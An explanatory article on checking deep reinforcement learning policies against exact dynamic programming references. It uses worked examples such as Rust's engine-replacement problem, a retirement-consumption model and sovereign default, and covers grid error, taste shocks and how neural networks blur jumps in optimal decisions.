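# Auditing deep reinforcement learning policies against exact dynamic programming solutions

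## Dynamic programming, deep reinforcement learning and a worked replacement problem

Dynamic programming is a family of methods for finding the best way to act when each choice affects the situation in which the next is made. Deep reinforcement learning addresses the same kind of problem by trial and error. An algorithm lets a neural network choose actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the network towards choices that turned out well. Dynamic programming gives exact or nearly exact answers, but only for small problems. Deep reinforcement learning can be applied to far larger ones, though there is no general guarantee that the resulting behaviour will be good. On a problem small enough for both, a researcher can compare the network's choices with the exact ones to measure how far the network falls short and in which situations. Economists are well placed to do this because they have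 spent decades building decision problems that a computer can solve.

### States, actions and the Bellman equation

One of the best known of these problems comes from Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to keep each bus's engine or install a new or rebuilt one. An old engine costs more to run and is more likely to fail on the road, but a replacement cost the company about $7,500 to $9,500, depending on the type of bus. The engines he replaced had run a little over 200,000 miles on average.

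The *state* is the information used to make the decision, here the mileage since the last replacement. The *action* is to keep or to replace. Each action has an immediate cost and a *transition*, the rule or probability distribution that determines the next state. The state must contain enough information to predict the next cost and the next state once the action is known. This requirement is called the Markov property. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 ten months from now counts as 0.35 today.

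Economists treat the discount factor as part of the problem because it describes how impatient somebody is. Reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting to tune, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Rawat's bus simulations use 0.95, where Rust used 0.9999 a month, because the higher figure made the network's training unstable. Comparing a network with an exact solution is fair only if both use the same discount factor.

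A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The *value function* of a policy is the expected discounted cost (or payoff, in problems about gains) from a state onward when somebody follows that policy. An *action value* is the expected discounted cost of taking one particular action now and following a stated policy afterwards. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties these together for the best possible policy:

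V\*(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ · E[ V\*(s′) ] }

Here s is the current state, a an action, c(s, a) its immediate cost, s′ the next state and E the average over the possible next states. The expression in braces is the action value of a, assuming the best policy is followed afterwards, and the optimal policy picks the action with the lowest action value. If the problem uses payoffs instead of costs, a maximum replaces the minimum. When the values of the next states are right, the best action can be found by comparing the actions available now, without comparing whole sequences of decisions.

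For Zurcher's problem, with mileage as the only state variable, Rust derived an optimal policy of replacing the engine once its mileage passes a threshold. The records did not fit a single threshold, since mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300. Whether a policy is optimal depends on what the decision-maker knows, so to account for this variation Rust expanded the state to include factors that Zurcher could see but the statistician could not.

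### Solving the equation, and what a grid costs

*Backward induction* solves a problem that has a last period by starting there and working back. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, illustrate it with a worker who lives for two periods and can either accept a wage offer permanently or draw unemployment benefit and wait for another offer. Suppose the benefit is 50, offers are 60 or 100 with equal chance, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The second period is solved first because the value of waiting depends on it. An unemployed worker takes any offer in that period, since no others will follow, so the expected wage is 80. Waiting in the first period is therefore worth 50 + 0.9 × 80 = 122. The worker should reject an offer of 60, which is worth 60 + 0.9 × 60 = 114, and accept an offer of 100, which is worth 190.

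Many problems have no last period. *Value iteration* starts from any guess at the value function, puts the guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the new guess and repeats. Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so after k sweeps the error is at most γᵏ times what it was at the start, whatever the guess. The method is slow when γ is close to 1. *Policy iteration*, which Ronald Howard proposed in 1960, computes the full value function of one policy, switches every state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats. In a problem with finitely many states and actions it arrives at an exactly optimal policy after finitely many rounds, and in a savings problem that Sargent and Stachurski timed it was about ten times faster than value iteration. (Problems with continuous states need a grid or some other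 approximation first, and there exactness has limits.)

All of this requires a pass through every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Bellman named this growth the *curse of dimensionality*. A grid with n points for each of d variables has nᵈ points. Scheidegger (2026) calculates in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* that, with n = 10, storing one number per point takes 800 kilobytes for five variables, 80 gigabytes for ten, and about 8 × 10¹¹ gigabytes for twenty. In Sargent and Stachurski's everyday example, a bookseller who holds between 0 and 10 copies of each of 100 titles has 11¹⁰⁰ possible inventories, far more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

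Scheidegger points out that the states an economy visits often fill well under one per cent of the box that a grid has to cover. Methods that concentrate on those states can therefore do much better than the number of grid points suggests, which is a large part of the case for neural networks. In *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality*, Fernández-Villaverde, Nuño and Perla (2024) deliberately chose "tame" over "break" because the curse still holds in the worst case.

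### Networks that learn from samples, and networks that know the model

A reinforcement learning algorithm of the *model-free* kind never uses the transition probabilities. It sees only samples: in this state, this action, this cost, that next state. The simulator may well contain a complete model of the problem, but the algorithm treats it as a black box. Q-learning, the classic method of this kind, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of each action value and after every sample moves the estimate a small step towards

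c + γ · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

the cost just paid plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the state that followed. This is the Bellman equation with one observed next state in place of the average over all of them. If Q is a table with an entry for every state and action, and the samples keep covering all of them, the estimates converge to the true action values under standard conditions on the step size.

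The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, replaces the table with a neural network, so adjusting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. This lets DQN handle more states than anyone could list, but it can also make training unstable. DQN reduces this instability in two ways. It stores past samples in a large buffer and trains on random draws from it, so that consecutive updates do not all come from the same stretch of experience. It also computes the targets from an older, frozen copy of the network, refreshed only occasionally, so that the targets do not move with every step. Using the same design for every game, DQN played at human level or above on 29 of 49 Atari video games.

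Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues in 2017, adjusts the policy directly. Its network takes a state and returns a probability for each action. The algorithm follows this policy for a while, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average in that state, and shifts probability towards the better actions. One large shift can ruin a working policy, so PPO tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, and its objective gains nothing from pushing that ratio further outside a narrow band around 1.

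Economists also use networks as *neural solvers*, which are easy to confuse with reinforcement learning. A neural solver's training objective includes the model's equations. Scheidegger describes one family, Deep Equilibrium Nets, on the Brock-Mirman growth model, in which output each period is split between consumption and capital for the next period. At the optimum, a unit of consumption given up today must be worth exactly what it brings tomorrow. The network outputs a level of consumption for each state, the program computes how far that level violates this condition, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared violation, differentiating through the model's equations. The method involves no rewards or trial and error over actions, and it uses simulation only to choose the states at which to check the equations.

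The difference affects what can go wrong in training, but it matters much less for checking the trained network, because both approaches produce a function that takes a state and returns an action. The Brock-Mirman model, in its standard form, has a known solution (invest a fixed share of output), and a researcher can compare either kind of network with it.

### The audit

The auditor chooses a problem small enough to solve by dynamic programming and solves it to get the *reference solution*. The auditor then trains a network on the same problem, with the same states, costs, transitions and discount factor, but without access to the solution, and freezes it. The frozen network represents the *learned policy*. The auditor goes through the states, records where the learned policy and the reference solution choose differently, and computes the cost of those differences. A check like this is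 necessary because, as Rawat notes, deep reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any warning sign.

Rawat ran a comparison of this kind on fleets of buses. Each engine has six mileage levels, so a fleet of N engines has 6ᴺ states, and the manager can replace only a limited number of engines per period. Value iteration took 0.54 seconds for three engines, 6.61 for four and 77.82 for five, about twelve times longer with each added engine. Rawat used plain Python and estimates that better code would be ten to a hundred times faster, but the times would still grow in the same way. For five engines, the average discounted cost was 276.7 under the optimal policy, 276.9 under DQN and 281.1 under a simple mileage cut-off, so DQN closed nearly all of the gap between the cut-off and the optimum. For six engines, with 46,656 states, Rawat did not run the exact method. DQN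 averaged 334.7, with a standard error of 1.86 over ten training runs, and the cut-off averaged 336.7. Without the optimal cost, it is impossible to tell whether DQN was still close to the optimum or had fallen back to roughly the level of the cut-off.

### An engine-replacement problem solved in full

Versions of Rust's problem are still used as test cases, including in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) and in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026), which uses Rust's estimated costs and 5,000-mile mileage bins. A much smaller, deterministic version has mileage values from 0 to 5 and a discount factor of 0.9. Keeping the engine for a month incurs a cost equal to its current mileage and adds 1 to the mileage, up to 5. Replacing it costs 6, and the next month starts at mileage 1 because the new engine has already run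 for a month.

Take first the policy of replacing whenever mileage reaches 3, and start counting at the moment of a replacement. The garage pays 6 now, 1 next month and 2 the month after, and in the third month it replaces again. One round therefore costs 6 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 8.52 in discounted terms. The same round then begins again three months later, so the total cost C satisfies C = 8.52 + 0.729 C, which gives C = 31.44. The other cut-offs work the same way:

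| Replace at mileage | Discounted cost of one round | Discounted cost of all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 60.00 |
| 2 | 6.90 | 36.32 |
| 3 | 8.52 | 31.44 |
| 4 | 10.71 | 31.13 |
| 5 | 13.33 | 32.55 |

Replacing at 4 is the best of these. That does not prove it optimal, since a policy need not be a cut-off, and two actions in each of six states give 64 policies. Checking it against the Bellman equation shows whether it is optimal. Replacement at mileage 4 or 5 costs 31.13 in total. Keeping at mileage 3 leads to mileage 4 a month later, so it costs 3 + 0.9 × 31.13 = 31.02, and repeating this calculation backwards gives the costs at 2, 1 and 0. The next table compares these costs with the cost of taking the other action in each state for one month and then following the cut-off at 4.

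| Mileage | Keep now | Replace now | Best action | Optimal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.13 | 31.13 | keep | 25.13 |
| 1 | 27.93 | 31.13 | keep | 27.93 |
| 2 | 29.92 | 31.13 | keep | 29.92 |
| 3 | 31.02 | 31.13 | keep | 31.02 |
| 4 | 32.02 | 31.13 | replace | 31.13 |
| 5 | 33.02 | 31.13 | replace | 31.13 |

The other action does not cost less in any state, so the values satisfy the Bellman equation and the policy is optimal among all 64 policies. The replacement column is constant because a replacement costs 6 and leads to mileage 1 regardless of the old engine's mileage.

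Policy iteration finds this answer in two improvements. It starts from the policy of never replacing, which costs 50 from mileage 5 onward. Under that policy's values, replacing is better from mileage 2 upwards, so the first improvement sets the cut-off at 2. Under the new policy's values, keeping is better at 2 and 3 and replacing is better at 4 and 5, so the second improvement raises the cut-off to 4. A third round changes nothing.

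Value iteration from a starting guess of zero takes longer, and it shows that a policy can be optimal while the value function it is derived from is badly wrong. After k sweeps it has solved the problem of a garage that closes in k months. With one month left, replacing is never worth its cost of 6. With two months left, the garage should replace at mileages 4 and 5, and with three months left, at 3 as well. The best choice at mileage 3 then goes back to keeping, switches to replacing again at six months, and stays at keeping from seven months onward. It flips because the two actions differ by only 0.11 in the final solution, so a small error in the values is enough to reverse the choice. By the seventh sweep the policy is right in every state, but the estimated cost at mileage 4 is 16.30, about half of the true 31.13. Bringing every value to within 0.01 of the true one takes 77 sweeps.

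## What makes a solution exact enough to serve as the reference

The engine problem has only six states, so its solution is exact. Most problems in economics involve quantities that vary continuously, such as wealth, and a computer cannot compute a solution for every level of wealth. The reference solution therefore contains some error, and a difference between it and the network's solution can come from either error or both. An auditor has to know how accurate the reference solution is before treating a difference as the network's mistake.

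### Four kinds of reference

The best reference is a closed-form solution, such as the fixed investment share in the Brock-Mirman growth model. In every state, any departure from that share beyond rounding is the network's error. However, closed-form solutions exist only for special combinations of preferences and technology, and a network that does well on these cases may do worse on others.

A finite problem solved to numerical precision is nearly as good. Value iteration, unlike policy iteration, stops with some small error in the values, but the auditor can work out whether the error is small enough. If every estimated value is within ε of the true one, every estimated action value is within γε of its true value, so the ranking of two actions is certainly right wherever their estimated action values differ by more than 2γε. The closest decision in the engine problem is at mileage 3, where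 the two action values differ by 0.11, so values accurate to about 0.03 are enough to rank the actions correctly. The solution is exact only for the finite problem. If an auditor sorts continuous mileage into 5,000-mile bins, the solution is exact for the binned problem, but a network trained on unbinned mileage has solved a different problem.

For a continuous problem without a closed-form solution, the usual method computes the value function at grid points and interpolates between them, often with straight lines. The auditor is then comparing two approximations. *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* (Peng and Guo, 2026) therefore reports "errors" when it has a closed-form solution and "differences" when it has only a grid solution. An auditor using a grid reference can attribute a disagreement to the network only if it is clearly larger than the grid's own error.

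The last kind is an exact solution of a simplified model. It is a valid reference for a network trained on that same model. If the network was trained on a richer model, a disagreement may mean that the network has responded to something the simplified model leaves out. The auditor can still run both policies in the richer model and compare their payoffs, but the exact solution is no longer guaranteed to be optimal there.

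### How a grid goes wrong where decisions switch

Interpolation works well on smooth functions and badly near kinks, and kinks arise when a problem combines a yes-or-no decision with a choice of amount. *The endogenous grid method for discrete-continuous dynamic choice models* (Iskhakov, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2017) analyses a worker who chooses each period how much to consume and whether to retire for good. Consuming c gives utility log c, and working for a period lowers utility by 1. In the main example, work pays 20 at the end of the period, savings earn no interest, the worker cannot borrow, and the discount factor is 0.98. The problem has a closed-form solution, so we can see exactly where a numerical method fails.

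In the second-to-last period, a worker with wealth M who retires has M to spend over two periods and consumes M/1.98 now. One who keeps working has M + 20 and consumes (M + 20)/1.98 now. Working raises utility from consumption by 1.98 · log((M + 20)/M), which exceeds the disutility of working, which is 1, when M is below 30.44. The value curves for working and retiring cross at that wealth, so the worker's value function, which is the higher of the two, has a kink there.

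The kink affects decisions a period earlier. For somebody working two periods before the end with wealth just under 30.56, the best plan is to consume 24.0 now and work again next period. Just above 30.56, the best plan is to consume only 17.2 now, save more, and retire next period. Consumption drops by 6.8 even though the person is working now in both cases. This drop puts a second kink in the value function, which causes another drop in the period before, and so on back to the start. With 20 periods, the worker's consumption rule in the first period has 19 downward jumps.

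Kinks also make the most common shortcut for finding the best consumption less reliable. The shortcut is to solve the Euler equation, the first-order condition that a unit consumed today must be worth as much as a unit saved. When the value function is concave, only one level of consumption satisfies this equation. Near a kink, several levels can satisfy it, such as one that goes with working next period and another with retiring. Each is better than nearby levels, but only one is best overall, so a solver that accepts the first solution it finds may return the wrong one.

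The *endogenous grid method*, which Christopher Carroll introduced in 2006, has this difficulty because it relies on the Euler equation. The method fixes savings, whereas an ordinary solver fixes today's wealth and searches for the best consumption. Savings determine next period's wealth, and backward induction has already given next period's consumption, so the Euler equation gives today's consumption without a search. Today's wealth is then the sum of savings and consumption.

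If the worker saves 10 two periods before the end, next period's wealth is 30, and the worker will keep working and consume 50/1.98 = 25.25. The Euler equation then gives consumption of 25.25/0.98 = 25.77 today, which corresponds to wealth of 35.77. If the worker saves 11 instead, next period's wealth is 31, and the worker will retire and consume 15.66. Today's consumption is then 15.98, which corresponds to wealth of 26.98. The higher savings correspond to lower wealth, so the two choices cannot both be optimal, because Iskhakov and colleagues prove that optimal savings in this problem never fall as wealth rises. The method has produced more than one answer over a range of wealth.

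When their extension detects the backward step, it splits the points into segments, computes the value of each candidate plan and keeps the plan with the highest value at each level of wealth. These highest values form the *upper envelope* of the segments. The program deletes the points below it and can add the crossing at 30.56 to the grid. With 2,000 points, the relative errors against the closed form were around one in ten thousand. Plain value iteration with 2,000 evenly spaced points, straight-line interpolation and a search over 10,000 levels of consumption made much larger errors and missed some of the jumps. Iskhakov and colleagues concede that better-placed points would have helped, but an auditor short of time would write this plain version.

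A numerical solution can also contain jumps that the true solution does not have. When income is random, the program has to average over possible incomes, usually by using a few representative values. With ten equally likely incomes, both value iteration and the extended endogenous grid method produced artificial jumps in the consumption rule. An auditor who trusted such a reference could mark a network wrong for having a smooth rule there, even if the smooth rule was correct.

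### Taste shocks smooth the kinks and change the problem

Many economists remove the kinks by adding a small random *taste shock* to the value of each option in each period. The decision-maker sees the shocks before choosing. Anyone who sees only the person's wealth can give no more than a probability for each choice. If the shocks follow the extreme value distribution with scale σ, that probability is

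P(work) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v₁ − v₀)/σ)),

where v₁ is the value of working and v₀ the value of retiring, before the shocks. The kinked maximum of v₁ and v₀ gives way to the smooth function σ · log(exp(v₁/σ) + exp(v₀/σ)). With σ = 0.05, a worker for whom working is better by 0.05 retires anyway with probability 27 per cent. Five periods before the end of the retirement problem, shocks of this size removed all four jumps in the consumption of people who go on working. Shocks with σ = 0.01 clearly removed only one.

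The result solves the smoothed problem. Iskhakov and colleagues prove that its value function differs from the original one by at most σ · log 2 times the sum of the discount factors over the remaining periods. In the first of 20 periods, with σ = 0.05, this bound is 0.58, more than half the disutility of working for one period. With σ = 0.01 it is 0.12, and it shrinks to zero as σ does.

The guarantee for decisions is weaker. At each level of wealth, the smoothed rule approaches the original as σ shrinks, but for any given σ, a rule without jumps cannot be close to a rule with jumps at every level of wealth. Somewhere near a drop of 6.8, the smoothed rule must be wrong by at least 3.4. An auditor interested in a *switching boundary*, the set of states at which the optimal action changes abruptly, should therefore either train the network on the smoothed problem too or compute the reference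 without smoothing.

Önder (2023), in *Black-box Optimizers vs Taste Shocks*, measured the effect in a model of a government that issues long-term debt and may default on it. Without taste shocks, a plain grid did not converge even with 1,000 points for debt and 1,000 for income. With them it did, but the simulated economy depended on how large they were:

| Method | Grid points (debt × income) | Scale of taste shocks | Debt, % of income | Default rate, % |
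|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with taste shocks | 350 × 200 | 0.003 | 73.90 | 5.06 |
| Grid with taste shocks | 350 × 200 | 0.0001 | 69.98 | 6.65 |
| Grid with taste shocks | 1,000 × 500 | 0.0001 | 70.71 | 6.62 |
| Grid with taste shocks | 1,000 × 500 | 0.00005 | 70.67 | 6.65 |
| Linear interpolation | not applicable | none | 70.69 | 5.83 |
| Spline interpolation | not applicable | none | 70.57 | 5.79 |

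On the same grid, cutting the scale of the taste shocks from 0.003 to 0.0001 raised the default rate by almost a third. When Önder added a second kind of government debt, the version with taste shocks never converged, and its results kept changing as the grid grew, until the computer ran out of memory.

### Checks that a reference should pass

The most basic check is to refine the grid and see how much the results change. *From Value Bounds to Policy-Distance and Active-Face Certificates* (Huh, 2026) does this for an investor who divides wealth between a safe and a risky asset on 30 dates in a year, using a signal that partly predicts the risky return. The paper's main subject is error bounds that do not need a reference, and Huh used the dynamic programming solution to check them afterwards. The table gives the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed final wealth that the investor would value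 as highly as following the optimal policy from a starting wealth of 1. The grid sizes are the number of signal values, the number of possible actions and the order of the numerical averaging over random shocks.

| Grid | Certainty equivalent | Distance from the finest grid's value | Root-mean-square distance from the finest grid's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 × 321 × 7 | 1.030133916 | 0.00000302 | 0.00087 |
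| 801 × 641 × 9 | 1.030131350 | 0.00000045 | 0.00055 |
| 1,201 × 961 × 11 | 1.030130896 | 0 | 0 |

Between the coarsest grid and the middle one, the distance in value fell by a factor of almost seven, while the distance in policy fell by a factor of only 1.6. Near an optimum, a small change in the action hardly affects the payoff, so the value converges long before the policy does. An auditor who wants to compare decisions therefore needs to use the distance in policy to judge whether the solution is exact enough.

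The acceptable amount of remaining movement depends on the size of the errors that the auditor wants to measure. Over ten training runs, the policy errors of Huh's networks averaged 0.017, and the smallest was 0.0065. Going from the coarsest to the finest grid moved the reference action in the audited states by 0.0006 on average and by at most 0.0016, about one step of an evenly spaced grid of 961 actions between 0 and the cap of 1.5. The reference is therefore accurate enough to measure the networks' errors, but not to reliably rank two networks whose actions differ by 0.001. Refinement also didn't change which of the audited states had a reference action of holding none of the risky asset, so the switching boundary was stable as far as we can tell from those states.

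Refinement detects errors only in the quantities that somebody refines. Huh kept the 30 trading dates fixed throughout and says the results carry no guarantee for continuous trading. Önder's table has a more worrying case. With taste shocks of 0.0001, the larger grid moved the default rate only from 6.65 to 6.62 per cent, which looks like convergence. Interpolation gave about 5.8 per cent, and Önder found that those results also stopped changing once the grid was fine enough. Both methods passed the refinement check but gave different default rates, so at least one of the rates is wrong.

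This is why a reference should also agree with the results of a second method, preferably one with different weaknesses. Iskhakov and colleagues used their own 2,000-point solution as the truth in simulation experiments, and spot-checked it against value iteration with a search over 1,000 levels of consumption. The results were essentially identical. A direct search does not depend on the Euler equation, so it avoids the errors that can arise when that equation has several solutions. Known properties of the optimum can also provide a check. In the retirement problem, consumption should stay level over a lifetime when interest exactly offsets impatience, and the simulated paths were perfectly flat despite the jumps in the rule that generated them.

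The auditor should also run the same diagnostic on the reference as on the network. Peng and Guo study *recursive utility*, a class of preferences that separates a person's attitude to risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time. In a growth model without a closed form, they computed two measures for both their network and a value iteration solution: the violation of the Euler equation and the *Bellman residual*, the amount by which an estimated value function fails to satisfy the Bellman equation. Both measures were of similar size for the two solutions. That gives no ground for treating the grid as the truth and the network as the suspect. (Near a switching boundary a small Euler violation would prove little anyway, since the wrong solution satisfies the equation too.)

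Peng and Guo's model has a closed-form solution in a special case, and there the grid was less accurate than the network. The grid's relative errors in value were typically between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, while the network's were mostly around or below 10⁻⁴, except near the lower edge of the grid. The grid's policy errors oscillated from one level of capital to the next, while the network's were smoother and generally smaller. The optimal policy in this case is again to invest a fixed share of output, so the oscillation can only come from the numerical method. Without the formula, an auditor would have seen a wavy disagreement between the two policies and could easily have blamed the network. This is weak evidence about networks and grids in general, because Peng and Guo were testing their own algorithm against one grid solution, and a finer grid might have done better. But a network also scored above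 its grid reference in a durable-goods model discussed later.

### An exact solution of too simple a model

All these checks test whether the computer has solved the stated problem, not whether it was the right problem to solve. Researchers often simplify a model until dynamic programming can handle it. With deep reinforcement learning, they can instead keep the richer model and accept an approximate solution. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches for fisheries management.

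With a single species, the optimal policy is often *constant escapement*, which catches everything above a certain stock level and nothing when the stock is below it. If the population follows the standard logistic growth curve, that level is half of what the environment can support, because growth is fastest there. Many real fisheries instead use some version of *constant mortality*, which takes a fixed fraction of the stock every year and avoids closing the fishery. The researchers compared these two rules with a network trained by a method based on PPO. They scored each over 100 simulated runs by its average reward and by how often it avoided near-extinction.

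In a one-species model whose stock can collapse past a tipping point, the network recovered the optimal constant escapement rule, so it passed an audit in the sense used so far. Constant mortality did considerably worse. In a model with three interacting species, of which the fishery caught one, the network and both rules did about equally well. When the fishery caught two of the three, the network did best, and constant mortality clearly beat constant escapement, the rule that is optimal for one species. The network still did best when one species' growth rate drifted over time, a rough stand-in for climate change. Its policy still resembled constant escapement, but the stock level at which fishing started depended on the abundance of the other species.

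An auditor who used the one-species solution as the reference for the two-catch fishery would have counted that dependence as error. But the comparison also favors the network, which was trained and scored in the same simulator, with perfect measurements of every stock. A real manager's rich model would have its own errors. It is somewhat reassuring that the network still outperformed constant escapement when the researchers randomly perturbed the model's parameters. They had no optimal policy for the three-species fisheries, so they could show that the network beat two simple rules there, but not how far it fell short of the best possible policy.

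## Why optimal decisions jump and why neural networks blur the jump

The reference solutions described so far switch abruptly between actions. The garage starts replacing engines at mileage 4, and the worker in the retirement problem cuts consumption sharply at certain wealth levels. Yet slightly more mileage or wealth hardly changes the expected total payoff.

### Continuous values and abrupt actions

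The job-search example from Sargent and Stachurski is the simplest case. In the first period, waiting is worth 122 and accepting a wage w is worth 1.9w. Suppose the first offer could be any amount. The value of the worker's position is the larger of these, so it stays at 122 until w reaches 64.21 and then rises steadily. Raising the offer from 64 to 64.5 adds only 0.55 to this value, but it changes the best action from rejecting to accepting.

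The same thing happens whenever the value of each option varies continuously with the state. The maximum of two continuous curves is also continuous, but which curve is higher can change only by jumping, because there are only two possibilities.

*Theoretical and Numerical Analysis of Approximate Dynamic Programming with Approximation Errors* (Heydari, 2014) proves that, in value iteration with a continuous range of actions, the minimised cost is continuous even where the optimal action jumps. Suppose the optimal action jumps from u₁ to u₂ at some state. If u₁ had a strictly lower cost than u₂ there, it would also have a lower cost in all nearby states, because costs vary continuously, and u₂ could not be optimal in any of them. The two actions must therefore have the same cost at the jump. This matters for neural networks because smooth approximators can be uniformly accurate only when the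 function they approximate is continuous. If value iteration starts from a continuous guess and uses a continuous approximator, the value function is continuous after any finite number of sweeps, but the policy may not be.

### Consumption at retirement

A yes-or-no decision often determines the best amount of something else. In the second-to-last period of the retirement problem that Iskhakov and colleagues solved, working and retiring are equally good at wealth of 30.44. Someone who works will receive another 20, so they should consume 25.47 now, while someone who retires should consume only 15.37. Consumption therefore falls by 10.1 where the best decision switches from working to retiring. The table compares these two plans with one that sets consumption halfway between them.

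| Plan at wealth 30.44 | Consumption now | Consumption next period | Utility over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 25.47 | 24.96 | 5.391 |
| Retire | 15.37 | 15.07 | 5.391 |
| Work, compromise consumption | 20.42 | 30.01 | 5.350 |
| Retire, compromise consumption | 20.42 | 10.01 | 5.275 |

The compromise is worse than both good plans. It is as bad as losing 2 per cent of consumption in both periods if the person works, and almost 6 per cent if the person retires.

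The retirement boundary also moves with age. Let S be the sum of the discount factors over the current and remaining periods, which is 1.98 in the second-to-last period. With the same parameters, the formulas of Iskhakov and colleagues give a retirement boundary at wealth of 20/(e^(1/S) − 1) and a size of 20/S for every drop in consumption. In the first of 20 periods, the worker needs wealth of about 322 to retire, and consumption has 19 drops of only 1.2 each, spaced about 12 apart between wealth of 108 and 322. A network for this problem has to learn many small jumps early in life and one large jump late in life.

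### Fixed costs and no-trade bands

Buying a durable good such as a house involves costs that do not shrink with the size of the change. A household therefore stays in a house that is somewhat too small until the mismatch is large enough to justify those costs, then moves to a much larger one. Its housing jumps at that point, as do its savings and usually its other spending.

The same logic applies to an investor who pays to trade. Suppose that holding x percentage points too little in shares costs x²/2 dollars, and that the broker charges a flat fee of $8. When the investor is 3.9 points short, doing nothing costs $7.61, less than the fee. At 4.1 points short, it costs $8.41, so the investor should pay the fee and buy all 4.1 points. The states in which the investor should not trade form a *no-trade band*, and at its edge the best trade jumps from nothing to 4 points. A compromise is again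 worse than either option. At exactly 4 points short, buying nothing and buying all 4 points each cost $8, while buying 2 points costs $10, the $8 fee plus $2 for the remaining shortfall.

If the broker charges $2 per point instead, the investor should trade only until the distance is 2, because correcting more is not worth the fee. At a distance of 2.1, the best trade is 0.1. This policy has a kink at the edge of the band but no jump, so a continuous network can follow it closely. In *Deep Learning in the Sequence Space*, Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička (2025) trained networks on a model with similar kinks, in which firms pay more to reduce their capital than to increase it. The error in the firms' Euler equation averaged less than 0.07 per cent at every level of capital and was only slightly larger near the kinks.

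### Sovereign default

In Önder's model, a government's value is the larger of the value of repaying its debt and the value of defaulting. A government that defaults pays nothing, loses part of its income, cannot borrow abroad for a random length of time, and later returns to the market without debt. When debt crosses the point where defaulting becomes more valuable than repaying, the government stops paying lenders, and consumption generally jumps too.

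What makes default unusual among these cases is that the location of the boundary affects prices. Lenders are willing to pay a price q for a bond that satisfies

q = E[ (1 − d′) · (δ + (1 − δ)(z + q′)) ] / (1 + r),

where d′ is 1 if the government defaults next period and 0 otherwise, δ is the share of the debt that matures each period, z is the interest payment on the rest, q′ is next period's bond price and r is the safe interest rate. If all debt matures after one period, this reduces to (1 − p)/(1 + r), where p is the probability of default. With r at 1 per cent, a misplaced boundary that raises p from 5 to 6 per cent lowers the price from 0.941 to 0.931. The government then raises less money from the same promise to repay, which changes how much it borrows and when it defaults. With long-term debt, q′ also depends on every later default decision. An error at the boundary can therefore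 change decisions in states far away from it.

The price itself does not have to jump. Next period's income is random, so slightly more debt only slightly widens the range of incomes at which the government defaults.

### Thresholds where the payoff jumps

In all these cases the options are about equally good at the boundary, so misplacing it slightly does little harm. A benefit that ends at an income threshold is different, because the payoff itself jumps. Suppose a benefit of $100 a month goes to anyone who earns at most $1,000. Somebody who earns $1,001 ends up $99 worse off than somebody who earns $1,000. For many people the best choice is to earn exactly $1,000, and if a network outputs $1,003 for them instead, they end up with $97 less.

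Heydari's proof assumes that costs vary continuously, so it does not cover the benefit. If past decisions have fixed this month's earnings, earnings are part of the state and the value function can jump at $1,000 too. A network that estimates values then has the same difficulty as one that outputs actions.

### How wide the blur has to be

Most neural networks are continuous functions of their inputs, so a network that outputs an amount must pass through every value between the two sides of a jump. Suppose the optimal rule is flat on both sides of a jump of size J, and the network's output changes by at most L per unit of the state. If the network matches the rule on both sides, the transition between them must be at least J/L wide. If the rule rises at rate m on both sides of a downward jump, as consumption does in the retirement problem, the minimum width is J/(L + m).

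In the second-to-last period of that problem, J is 10.1 and m is about 0.5. A network with L = 2 needs a ramp about 4 wide, for example from wealth of 28.4 to 32.4, where it outputs compromises like those in the table. In the first period, where the drops are 1.2 and m is 0.06, the same network could fit all 19 ramps into about 5 per cent of the wealth range between the first and last jump. With L = 0.2, the ramps would take up about 40 per cent of that range.

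A steeper network has a narrower ramp, which lowers its average error, but its largest error near the jump is still at least J/2. For the narrowest possible ramp, centred on a jump with flat sides, the absolute error summed over all states is J²/(4L), so doubling L halves it. An auditor who reports only the largest error would miss this improvement.

Training can in principle narrow the ramp, because larger weights can make a network steeper. However, only samples from inside the ramp drive this steepening, and fewer samples fall there as the ramp narrows. A continuous policy therefore always has some error in the *discontinuous decision region*, the states close to a switching boundary. Most of the network's error may still be elsewhere, because the network can also be wrong far from any boundary.

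The blur also need not reduce the overall payoff much. Chen and Dang (2026), in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, study a retiree who repeatedly decides how much to withdraw from a pension fund and how to invest the rest. The optimal withdrawal is "bang-bang", switching between the smallest and the largest amount allowed. Chen and Dang prove that the payoff of the best network approaches the optimum as the network and the training sample grow. They argue that uniform accuracy, meaning a small error in every state, is the wrong goal for such a policy. The networks' withdrawal and investment rules also agreed closely with a grid solution.

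The proof requires the optimal policy to have zero probability of landing exactly on a jump. Random investment returns make this plausible for a pension fund. The condition could fail for a benefit with a limit on savings, where people may deliberately save exactly up to the limit. The proof also assumes that training finds the best weights, and it doesn't give the width of the ramp for a network of a particular size.

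### Scoring options or randomising between them

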